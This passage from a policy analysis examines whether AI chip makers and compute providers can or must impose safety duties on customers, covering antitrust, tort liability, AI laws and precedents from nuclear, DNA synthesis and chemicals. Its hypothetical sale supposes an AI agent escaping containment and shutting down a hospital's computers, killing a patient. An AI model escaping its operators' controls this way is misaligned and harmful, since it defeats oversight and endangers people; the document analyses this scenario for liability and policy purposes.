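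Suppliers might not be able to defend the agreement by arguing that it made the public safer. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, and claimed that cheap engineering would endanger lives. The Supreme Court rejected this defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more willing to accept the defence from AI companies, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from them, but he doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years testing this in court.

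Chip makers would also struggle to argue that their agreement was too small to affect competition. Until the authorities withdrew them in December 2024, US guidelines offered a safe harbour to many collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Nvidia alone has about three times that share by one measure.

Competitors may still work together on some things. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Plan Guide for When Business Rivals Can Share Data* (2026) gives the design of industry standards as an example. Chip makers could help write a standard test of whether a developer can contain its AI agents, and each could then decide for itself whether to require it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, so a company that really decides alone is fairly safe from it.

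Companies can abuse standards too. In 1980 an American fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Steel producers, who made the competing product, recruited 230 people to join and vote against approval, which failed by four votes. The Supreme Court later held that the steel producers could be liable under antitrust law. Many of the antitrust experts whose views appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had similar worries. Most opposed a special exemption for AI safety, and one recalled a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. But several wanted clearer guidance from the authorities, and one suggested a standard-setting organisation. If chip makers set one up, it should also give votes to developers, independent researchers and small hardware companies.

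Before acting, suppliers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which it states whether it intends to challenge their plan. Stanley Woodward, who runs the department's antitrust division, has said that any leading developer with a concern would get a meeting, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He also referred to a 2014 policy statement that companies may generally share technical information about cyber threats. By analogy, a compute provider could probably warn its competitors that an AI agent was attacking other companies, and tell them how to recognise it. But the statement did not cover sensitive commercial information such as prices and customers, so if Nvidia learned that a worrying developer had ordered 50,000 chips, it should tell the regulator and not AMD.

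A letter from the Justice Department would not stop anyone else from suing. Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports that eleven states and the District of Columbia oppose exceptions for particular industries. Private plaintiffs can also sue, and can win three times their losses. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that paying subscribers sued the four developers in September 2026 over an alleged agreement to slow down. The alleged coordination consists largely of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and statements by his rivals supporting it the same day. The subscribers may struggle to prove that this was an agreement, but defending against even a weak lawsuit costs money. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often cite the caution of their companies'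 lawyers as a central reason the companies don't cooperate more on security.

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in the U.S. Senate in July 2026, would go further than a letter by exempting two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law. Companies could share information about serious AI risks, but not as a cover for price-fixing or boycotts. They could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they first described the risk and the planned restriction to the Justice Department.

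Both exemptions apply to companies in general, so they would cover chip makers. The explicit ban on boycotts applies only to sharing information. Nvidia and AMD could therefore argue that an agreement to withhold chips from a reckless developer was a permitted way of limiting training, although a court might disagree. The two companies would have to prove they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for the sake of security, which would be hard for a chip maker that had invested in one of the developer's competitors. The government would keep their notice secret, so the developer might never learn of the accusation. A fairer version would let the developer see the accusation and reply.

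A law that imposed the condition directly would be simpler. If Congress required every chip maker to hold back very large orders from developers that had failed the test, chip makers would not need to agree with each other on anything. Felstead likewise argues that developers who obey a binding legal duty are not conspiring.

### Would someone else sell the chips?

A refusal achieves little if a competitor fills the order. Google is the most serious alternative to Nvidia. Its TPUv7 is about as fast as Nvidia's B200 on paper, and Epoch AI estimates that Google already ships more than a third as much AI computing power as Nvidia. NDTV reports that AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several AI developers, but AMD ships far less computing power than Google.

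Huawei ships only about a twentieth as much as Nvidia. If Nvidia refused a developer that wanted a tenth of its output, Huawei's entire output would fill only half the order. Huawei's chips are also slower. By Huawei's own specifications, the Ascend 950, announced in September 2025, has about half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100. Huawei can partly make up for this by connecting more chips, but that uses more electricity. An American developer would also take a legal risk, because the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips could violate export controls.

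A developer could instead design its own chips, but that usually takes years, and the developer would then have to compete with Nvidia and AMD for space in TSMC's factories. So while chips are scarce, Nvidia's refusal to sell would probably delay a large developer by months. That delay will probably shorten, because JPMorgan's figures on future contracts suggest that leading developers are already becoming less dependent on Nvidia.

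This evidence makes it difficult to argue both that Nvidia would become a gatekeeper and that its refusals would be useless. Nvidia can decide who may build AI only if competitors can't easily replace its chips, and in that case its power is a real concern, but its refusals will work. Both objections can hold only if large developers have alternatives and small ones don't, which seems roughly true.

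Suppose a refusal would be only partly effective. Its benefit is then:

benefit of refusing = expected harm from the sale × share of that harm that the refusal prevents

If a sale to a careless developer creates a 1% chance of $1 billion of harm, the expected harm is $10 million. If competitors would replace 90% of the chips, and the harm is proportional to the number of chips, refusing the sale prevents $1 million of expected harm, which may still be worthwhile. Refusing costs Nvidia almost nothing when chips are scarce, because it can sell the same ones to a more careful customer. When chips are plentiful, Nvidia would lose the sale, and refusing might prevent no harm because competitors could fill the whole order.

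In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case that bears on whether "others would sell it anyway" is an excuse. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would do it with more enthusiasm. A consequentialist would probably tell George to accept, because less harm would result. Williams thought this overlooked the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves.

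A chip maker can use the consequentialist's argument only if its sale is less harmful than a competitor's. That might be true if Nvidia required a containment test and the competitor required nothing. The developer could even end up in a country with weaker oversight, a danger that Heim and colleagues raise about compute rules in general. But if Nvidia sells on the same terms as the competitor, it can't use this argument.

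If a supplier could excuse a sale by saying that a competitor would have made it anyway, Nvidia could cite AMD and AMD could cite Nvidia, and neither would ever be responsible for a sale that both knew to be reckless. On Lepora and Goodin's account of complicity, the seller's blame depends on what it contributed and what it knew, and a competitor's willingness to sell changes neither. That willingness lowers the benefit of refusing, sometimes to nothing, but it does not clear a seller that knew the sale was reckless. It is also a good reason to prefer a rule that covers every supplier.

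### Dependence on the donor

Donated computing time can weaken competition among suppliers if recipients become tied to the donor. Ramzanali includes free cloud credits and high switching costs among the features that make the cloud market less competitive. A laboratory that accepts credits stores its data with the provider, writes programs for the provider's machines and trains students to use them. Providers also charge fees for moving data out.

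Suppose a laboratory's three-year gift of computing ends and it has to start paying $400,000 a year. Another supplier would charge 20% less, saving it $80,000 a year. But rewriting the laboratory's software for the other supplier's chips would take an engineer a year and cost $150,000. The laboratory would need to use the new chips for almost two years to recover that cost, so one with a two-year grant would probably stay with its current supplier.

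The effect on the chip market would be small at first, since Nvidia's British gift is worth only $50 million a year. The effect could grow as students take their skills and habits to companies that spend far more. Safety research might also suffer, because a monitoring tool that runs only on Nvidia's hardware is of little use to a developer that trains its models on TPUs.

Donors could avoid most of this by giving portable grants, which researchers can spend with any supplier. Portable grants would cost a supplier more than spare time on its own machines, so some suppliers would give less. As a compromise, several suppliers could donate credits to one fund, which would let researchers choose among the suppliers and set aside some cash for moving data and rewriting software. Researchers could also publish code that runs on more than one kind of chip, though this may not be worth the extra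 work on a small project.

### Which requests carry the most risk

The risks to competition differ greatly between the four things that people ask of suppliers:

| Risk | Funding research | Public disclosure | Cooperation with regulators | Refusals and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs burden small suppliers | Low, if the amount depends on revenue | Moderate | High without a size threshold | Moderate |
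| A dominant supplier acts as gatekeeper | None | Low | Low, if the regulator decides | High |
| Suppliers form a cartel | Low | Moderate, if they reveal prices or plans | Low, if only the regulator sees the data | High, if they act together |
| Buyers go elsewhere | Low | Low | Moderate, if only one country has the rule | High |
| Researchers depend on the donor | High for donated computing time, low for cash | None | None | None |

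Disclosure requirements could help chip makers act as a cartel, because public information also reaches competitors. If every chip maker published its planned deliveries and prices, they could keep prices high without meeting. The public would learn nearly as much about where chips go from total sales by country, published a few months late, and those figures would be far less useful to a cartel.

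Chip makers could fund research together. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits damages to actual losses if the partners notify the government. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that the Act gives only partial protection to developers that want to slow down together. A shared fund for containment tests is much closer to the ordinary joint research the Act was written for. The companies could not agree on a surcharge to pay for it, however, since that would be a kind of price-fixing.

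A small levy would avoid even that risk, because the government would set the rate. If it applied to all new AI chips, including those a company makes for its own data centres, Google could not escape it by using its TPUs itself instead of selling them. At 0.1%, the charge on a $30,000 chip would be $30, which is too little to make a customer switch to Huawei.

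## What does the law already require?

No law in force in the EU, Britain or the United States requires an AI hardware supplier to fund safety research, through a levy or otherwise. The AI laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such requirement. International law does not impose one either. Even *From Compute to Coercion*, which argues for regulating compute providers, does not claim that private companies have a general duty of due diligence under international law.

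Compute providers have some legal duties concerning what their customers do. Heim and colleagues list laws on reporting child sexual abuse material, protecting personal data and restricting terrorist content. Each law covers a particular kind of data or content, and none covers an AI model that its developer can't control.

Suppliers might also have to pay compensation when AI harms someone. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, so liability could lead suppliers to fund safety research even though no law requires it. This incentive is stronger when courts are more likely to hold suppliers liable.

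### Sound parts in dangerous products

In most American states, the maker of a component that isn't defective is not liable just because another company built it into a dangerous product. The American Law Institute set out the rule in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law that many courts follow.

A small company called Vitek made jaw implants containing Teflon, which DuPont sold for many industrial uses. The implants broke up inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. A federal appeals court ruled for DuPont in 1996. The Teflon itself was not defective, and the danger came from Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw. The court did not expect the seller of such a versatile material to be an expert in every product that might contain it. Nvidia could make the same argument about its processors.

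The rule also helps keep useful parts on sale. Some suppliers had stopped selling materials to implant makers because they feared lawsuits, so Congress gave them extra protection in 1998.

A component maker is liable if the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. A processor would be defective if a flaw let one customer's program read another's data, but not if it correctly performed every operation in training a dangerous model.

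A component maker can also be liable if it was substantially involved in integrating its component into the design of the finished product, and this made the product defective. Building a component to the customer's specifications is not enough. The Supreme Court recognised a further exception in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), though only in maritime law. Equipment makers had sold the US Navy pumps and turbines that needed asbestos parts to work, and the Court held that the makers had to warn of a danger they knew about if users probably didn't know about it. This exception would rarely apply to AI chips, which don't need a dangerous model to work.

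A plaintiff has already used the exception for taking part in the design against a company that supplies AI hardware. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company founded by former Google engineers, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had helped develop the underlying model and supplied the cloud computing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her to pursue Google both as a component maker and for aiding and abetting. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. A chip maker that had no part in developing the model would have a much better defence, because Google allegedly did far more than rent out processors.

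### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defective model just as a car maker is liable for defective brakes. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless.

A component maker is also liable if its defective component made the finished product defective, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The victim can then claim the full amount from either company. But the component maker escapes liability if it can show that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it.

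This is close to the American rule, although European claimants have some advantages. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant presents a plausible case. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

It is less clear when a chip in a data centre counts as a component of an AI model. A chip that helped to train the model is no longer involved when someone uses the model. A rented chip that runs the model is more closely connected, because the Directive's definition of a component includes digital services that a product needs to function. A compute provider whose faulty security let an agent escape might therefore be liable even if the chipmaker is not.

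Only individuals can claim under the Directive, and only for certain kinds of damage, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A company in Hugging Face's position could not use it to claim for a break-in. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Helping someone else do wrong

A supplier whose products aren't defective may still be liable for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly helping someone else commit a wrong. This is the closest legal equivalent of complicity. The US Supreme Court has recently made it hard to prove against companies that sell to everyone.

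The U.S. Supreme Court case *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh et al* (2023) concerned a 2017 attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul, where an ISIS gunman killed 39 people. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, alleging that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and had not done enough to stop it. The family relied on an anti-terrorism statute that covers anyone who aids and abets an attack "by knowingly providing substantial assistance", according to Willamette Law Online's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023).

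All nine justices ruled for the companies. They held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. The companies had treated ISIS like any other user, and their algorithms had recommended its videos in the same way as cooking videos. Nobody alleged that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* stresses that the defendant must have assisted the particular wrongful act, not just supported a general "enterprise."

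The Court left room for other outcomes in *Taamneh*. It discussed an older case in which a woman who did the bookkeeping for a burglar was liable for a murder he committed during a burglary, even though she wasn't there. It also suggested that a seller might be liable if it supplied something very dangerous or did business in an unusual way. In *Direct Sales* (1943), the Court had upheld the conviction of a drug company that kept mailing a country doctor far more morphine than his patients could have needed. The law firm Akerman points to a short opinion in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson called the *Taamneh* ruling narrow in important respects.

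Two years later the Court applied similar reasoning to companies that make physical products. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor because criminals were smuggling their guns across the border. A 2005 statute gives gun makers immunity from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, unless they knowingly broke a law on gun sales. Mexico argued that the manufacturers had broken such a law by aiding and abetting dealers who sold guns illegally. According to the Congressional Research Service, the trial court dismissed the case and an appeals court revived it, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Mexico.

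Mexico alleged that the manufacturers knew some dealers were selling to traffickers and kept supplying them. But it did not identify the illegal sales they had supposedly assisted, and most of the manufacturers sold to wholesalers, not directly to dealers. Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed stricter controls on dealers. The Court answered that a company's failure to stop other people's crimes is rarely aiding and abetting unless the company had a separate duty to act. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* notes that the manufacturers can still be sued in other circumstances.

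Chip makers lack the statutory immunity that gun makers have, so someone harmed by AI could sue a chip maker directly for carelessness. Mexico had to prove that gun makers aided and abetted because the statute blocked its ordinary claim that they had been careless.

### Cisco in China

Unlike the social media companies and the gun makers, Cisco, which makes networking equipment, allegedly built something especially for the wrongdoers. Members of the religious movement Falun Gong claimed that Cisco's engineers had designed part of China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system to identify them, and that officials then used the information to arrest and torture them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent describes alleged marketing materials in which Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong.

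The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* on 23 June 2026, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. A majority of six held that judges may not create new rights to sue under the statute. They reasoned that this is a job for Congress, particularly because such lawsuits can damage foreign relations. The ruling also prevents victims from using the statute to sue a company for helping their torturers, since they cannot use it to sue the torturers themselves.

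One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. The Act allows claims against anyone who "subjects" a person to torture, and the Court held that this does not include those who merely assist. Jackson and Justice Elena Kagan agreed with that part of the result, and only Sotomayor dissented from it.

*Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, concludes that the decision largely removes a serious risk for multinational companies. But the decision was about who may create a right to sue, so it is no guide to what a supplier ought to do. If the allegations were true, Cisco was complicit on almost any moral account, but its victims had no claim under either statute.

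Other countries may treat suppliers more harshly. In the 1980s the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat sold Iraq large amounts of thiodiglycol, a chemical with ordinary uses in ink and textiles. Iraq turned it into mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005 because he knew what Iraq was using the chemical for.

### Chips in Russian missiles

The most direct test of a chip maker's liability for what its customers' customers do is under way in Texas. On 8 July 2024, a Russian missile hit a children's hospital in Kyiv. That September, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments at a hearing that Russia could not have made many of its weapons without their technology (Blumenthal 2024, *Chair Blumenthal Opening Statement*). A company that has been told this can no longer claim to be unaware of the general problem, but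 it still may not know which of its sales supplied a particular missile.

In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and a distributor, Mouser Electronics, for negligence. They claimed that the companies had failed to take reasonable care, not that they wanted to help Russia. According to the complaint, quoted by The Texas Lawbook, government agencies, investigators and journalists had warned that the companies' products were reaching Russian and Iranian weapons programmes. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers also claimed that the federal government had told three of the companies that their practices did not follow export law, but he would not describe his evidence (Curriden, 2026, *TI, Intel, AMD and Mouser Successfully Move Ukrainian Lawsuits to Federal Court*).

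The companies answered that they had sold lawful products that somehow ended up in Russian weapons. Their lawyers pointed out that the missiles contained chips from many manufacturers, so the plaintiffs could not show whose chips were in the ones that hurt them. They also argued that federal export law ruled out a claim under Texas law. The plaintiffs replied that export law itself requires companies to know their customers and look for warning signs. When Judge Sidney Fitzwater asked how a court would know what ordinary care was, the plaintiffs' lawyer suggested "expert testimony and common sense" (Curriden, 2026, *Tech Companies Make Their Case for Dismissing Ukrainian Tort Lawsuits*).

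Fitzwater dismissed the case on 1 July 2026. He rejected the companies' argument about export law, but held that the plaintiffs had not adequately alleged causation. They had to show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in their injuries, and that the injuries would not have happened without it (Curriden, *Judge*, 2026). He let them revise their complaint (Brewer, *Ukrainian Civilian Suit Against Semiconductor Cos. Dismissed*, 2026). At a November hearing on the revised complaint, he seemed doubtful that the companies had a duty to keep their parts out of Russian missiles, and asked where Texas law imposed one (Brewer, *Judge Doubts Ukrainians Can Tie Semiconductors To Strikes*, 2026).

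The plaintiffs may well lose, and other courts don't have to follow the July ruling. But the ruling is useful to future claimants against AI chip makers, because it suggests that a company can't defeat a negligence claim just by pointing out that export controls already regulate its sales.

### One sale of AI chips

Suppose a chip maker is about to deliver 20,000 standard processors to an American developer. An auditor warns it that the developer's AI agents have twice escaped from their test environment. The chip maker asks no questions and delivers the chips. Three months later, an agent running on them escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Her family sues the chip maker.

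| Claim | What the family must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Component liability, US | The chips were defective, or the chip maker helped to design them into a product and made it defective | Fails |
| Component liability, EU (if the patient was in Europe) | A defective chip made the developer's product defective | Fails |
| Aiding and abetting | The developer committed a wrong, and the chip maker consciously and culpably took part in it | Probably fails |
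| Negligence | The chip maker had a duty to take care, neglected it, and so caused the death | Uncertain |

The component claims fail because the chips worked properly. They would be much stronger if a security flaw in the chips had let the agent out. The American claim might also succeed if the chip maker's engineers had helped design the system meant to contain the agents.

In a claim for aiding and abetting, the warning would prove that the chip maker knew of the danger. But the claim also requires participation, and selling ordinary chips on ordinary terms shows only indifference. Victims of the Hamas attack of October 2023 sued the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, alleging that its weak customer checks had let terrorist groups move money. A federal judge dismissed the claim in May 2026. He found the allegations troubling but the link to the attack too weak, according to JNS's *Federal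 judge dismisses Oct. 7 victims’ lawsuit against Binance*. The family would have a better case if the chip maker had behaved more like the morphine seller, for example by rushing the delivery so that the developer could start before the auditor published its findings.

The family's best chance is a negligence claim. American courts generally don't require a company to control other people's behaviour, but they sometimes hold a supplier liable for giving something dangerous to a person who is plainly unfit to have it. In 1997 Florida's Supreme Court allowed such a claim against K-Mart, which had sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in his form. The man then shot his former girlfriend. The family would argue that the auditor's warning made the developer's unfitness just as plain. A judge might reply that a processor isn't dangerous in the way a rifle is, and that it is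 harder for a chip maker to assess a developer than for a shop assistant to recognise that a customer is drunk.

The family would also have to prove causation. This might be easier than in the Ukrainian case, because the developer's records could show which chips the agent ran on. But if the developer had plenty of older chips and would have run the same agent on those, the death would probably have happened anyway.

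So the chip maker might have to pay, but it wouldn't have much to fear. Its expected cost is:

expected cost = probability of the accident × damages × probability that a court holds the chip maker liable

If there were a 1% chance of an accident causing $1 billion in damages, and a 5% chance that a court would hold the chip maker liable, the expected cost would be $500,000, which Nvidia earns in about a minute. These figures are invented, but the chance of liability would have to be far higher to give a chip maker a strong reason to fund safety research.

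The negligence claim also depends heavily on the auditor's warning. If no auditor had contacted the chip maker, the family would have trouble showing that the company should have known. Under liability law, a supplier can therefore benefit from not asking questions. The US export rule of November 2026 avoids this by presuming knowledge when a data centre refuses to answer.

### Whom the AI laws bind

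The EU's AI Act mainly binds companies that develop AI systems or models, import or distribute them, or use them in their work. Selling or renting out processors does not bring a company under it. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models normally apply to those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also document how much compute it used. It may need its compute provider's records to do so, but the Act does not require the provider to keep or check them.

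Of the EU AI Act's provisions, Article 25 comes closest to covering chips. It concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Anyone who supplies "tools, services, components, or processes" for such a system must agree in writing with its developer on what information and technical help the developer needs to comply with the Act.

The Act doesn't define "components" in this article or exclude hardware, so a lawyer could argue that a processor is one. However, the Act's explanation of the article mentions training and testing models and integrating them into software, which suggests that legislators had in mind things that affect how a system behaves. A standard chip probably isn't covered, but renting out compute for training could be a "service". Even on the broadest reading, the supplier would have to provide documents and technical help, not fund research. The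 EU has also postponed its rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they have followed it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. Nvidia's revenue is far above $500 million, so it would have all these duties if it trained a large enough model, but selling chips to a company that trains one doesn't make Nvidia subject to them.

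An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough compute to train a very large model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the legislature left these duties out of SB 53. SB 53 includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for AI that is safe and benefits the public. The University of California may accept private donations for the cluster, so chip makers could contribute, but the law does not require them to.

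New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also places its safety duties on large developers. Illinois' SB 315 is aimed at developers of the most advanced models, not their suppliers. Under these state laws, a compute provider that noticed a customer's agent attacking other companies would not have to report it unless the provider was also the developer.

### Checking suppliers but not customers

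The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive requires very large companies to look for harm to human rights and the environment in their operations and to act on what they find. The EU amended the Directive in February 2026. It now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies that earn more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU. The amendment also removed a common European right for victims to sue, though they may still be able to sue under national law. Companies must comply from July 2029.

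The Directive requires a company to examine its own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". This chain includes the businesses that supply the company with materials and services. Downstream, it includes only businesses that distribute, transport or store the company's products on its behalf. Neither the original Directive nor the amended version covers what customers do with a product. The Directive also excludes the distribution of products that need an export licence, once a government has granted the licence.

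This is much narrower than the UN Guiding Principles, under which a company should also consider harm its customers cause. ASML is easily large enough for the Directive to apply. From 2029 it will have to look for forced labour among the companies that supply its metals and lenses, but it won't have to ask how anyone uses the chips its machines make.

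## What happened when other industries gave suppliers safety duties?

Companies that sell reactors, synthetic DNA, chemicals and painkillers have had safety duties that extend beyond their own premises. These duties came from voluntary codes, conditions on government money, a tax and a drug law. Their cost to suppliers depended more on who could enforce them than on how dangerous the product was.

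### Nuclear power

A reactor vendor, the company that designs and builds a nuclear power station, knows far more about its customers than a chip maker does. A reactor has one main purpose, the vendor knows where it will be built and who will run it, and the vendor and operator often work together for decades.

In September 2011, nine vendors adopted principles for exporting nuclear reactors. The companies came from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2011), the think tank that had organised the talks. *Reactor vendors sign up to code* (World Nuclear News) reports that they included every reactor exporter at the time. A customer that all nine refused would therefore have had no other supplier.

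The text, available in Framatome's *Principles of Conduct* (2022), sets out six areas in which vendors should make "good faith efforts": safety, security, environmental protection, compensation for nuclear damage, nonproliferation and ethics. It leaves ultimate responsibility for regulating a plant to the customer's country. The code was voluntary and not legally binding (AFP, *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct*, 2011). Vendors met periodically to review how they were applying it, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, but no outsider had the power under the code to penalise a vendor that ignored it. It is hard to tell whether the code has ever stopped a sale.

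Liability law places even less responsibility on vendors. In most countries with nuclear power, the plant's operator is liable for an accident even if a supplier's mistake caused it. Under this rule, which lawyers call channelling, victims don't have to work out which of hundreds of contractors was at fault, and one company can insure the whole plant. The rule dates from the 1950s and 1960s, when vendors were unwilling to build reactors if a single accident could bankrupt them.

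After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power, owed compensation that has exceeded ¥10 trillion. The Japanese government had to provide much of the money up front. Thousands of people also sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi, which had supplied the reactors, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because the law allowed claims only against the operator.

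India departed from this rule in 2010. A gas leak at an American company's pesticide plant in Bhopal had killed thousands of people in 1984, and many Indian politicians did not want to shield foreign suppliers again. Under the 2010 law the operator still paid the victims, but it could recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* calls this exposure open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter the Indian market.

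India gave up most of this exception in December 2025, when parliament passed a new law (World Nuclear News, *India's nuclear-focused SHANTI Bill completes legislative process*). An operator can now recover money from a supplier only if their contract allows it or in cases of deliberate damage. According to the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025), the change brings India into line with a 1997 convention and doubles the maximum liability for operators of the largest plants to 30 billion rupees, or roughly $330 million. The government covers further damage up to a little over $400 million. CSIS's *Back in Play* predicts that American companies will compete for Indian contracts now that the law has removed most of suppliers' liability.

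The Wire objects that the new law also keeps victims' claims out of the civil courts. *Shared Liability* (Rathore, 2026) argues that the old rule gave suppliers a financial reason to build safely. That is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from India's experience, because few foreign suppliers entered the market and no major accident tested the rule. There is better evidence that the rule kept suppliers away.

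Nuclear law shields the vendor from liability, but in return it requires the operator to have a licence, carry insurance and pay for damage even if the operator was not careless. Developers of advanced AI generally need neither a licence nor insurance. If chip makers cited the nuclear precedent and legislators shielded them without imposing similar duties on developers, victims of an AI accident would get much less protection than victims of a nuclear one.

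Leaving supplier liability to contracts, as India now does, also favours suppliers with bargaining power. While chips are scarce, few developers could persuade Nvidia to accept liability for an accident.

### DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order have a problem closer to a chip maker's, because nearly all their customers are ordinary laboratories but a malicious customer could do enormous harm.

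Many of the largest companies that make synthetic DNA belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, founded in 2009. Its members agree to compare each order with a database of dangerous organisms and toxins, and to check who the customer is. If an order raises concern, trained staff investigate before deciding whether to fill it.

In the United States, federal guidance had recommended since 2010 that DNA companies screen orders, but didn't require it. In April 2024 the Biden administration published a framework under which researchers with federal grants would have to buy from companies that screen. Companies that didn't screen would break no law but would lose those customers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. His AI Action Plan that July still supported the grant condition, and proposed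 that DNA companies share information about suspicious customers.

More recent proposals would require screening regardless of who funds the research. The European Commission included this requirement in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, and US senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill with a similar aim in January 2026.

Tests of screening have given mixed results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus with 38 companies, and 36 of them delivered. The companies had promised to check orders as well as customers, and the order checks mostly failed to stop these deliveries. The companies could reply that the buyer was a genuine research organisation, so a check on the customer would have raised no alarm.

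In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal *Science* that screening software also missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This improvement depended on someone testing the safeguards and on the developers cooperating. Requiring companies only to have screening software would not have revealed the problem.

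Suppliers pay for the screening itself, including staff time spent on orders that turn out to be harmless, but much of the work on improving it has come from outside these companies. Philanthropists, for instance, have supported non-profits such as SecureDNA and IBBIS, which give away screening software.

The comparison with AI fails mainly because a DNA order describes the product. The company can read the sequence and check it against a database, however imperfectly. An order for 20,000 processors doesn't describe the model the customer will train on them, and no database lists dangerous training runs. A chip maker could copy DNA companies' checks on customers much more easily than their checks on orders.

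### Chemicals: a voluntary programme

The American chemical industry started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, largely to repair its reputation after Bhopal. The Chemical Manufacturers Association made it a condition of membership. Its six codes covered matters such as pollution, emergencies and worker safety. Two of them asked members to check and help train their suppliers and customers.

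But the codes set no targets for pollution. Each company chose its own goals and assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to verify the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as gentle, with no tough enforcement behind it.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the best-known study of the programme, covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. It used pollution reports from 1987 to 1996, which American factories had to file with the government, so it could compare the years before and after the programme began. The number of participating firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. These firms were large and owned about a third of the plants.

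A pound of arsenic does much more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity:

weighted emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental release that a company must report. It is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release:

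relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − predicted weighted emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged the scores for each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how this average changed from year to year.

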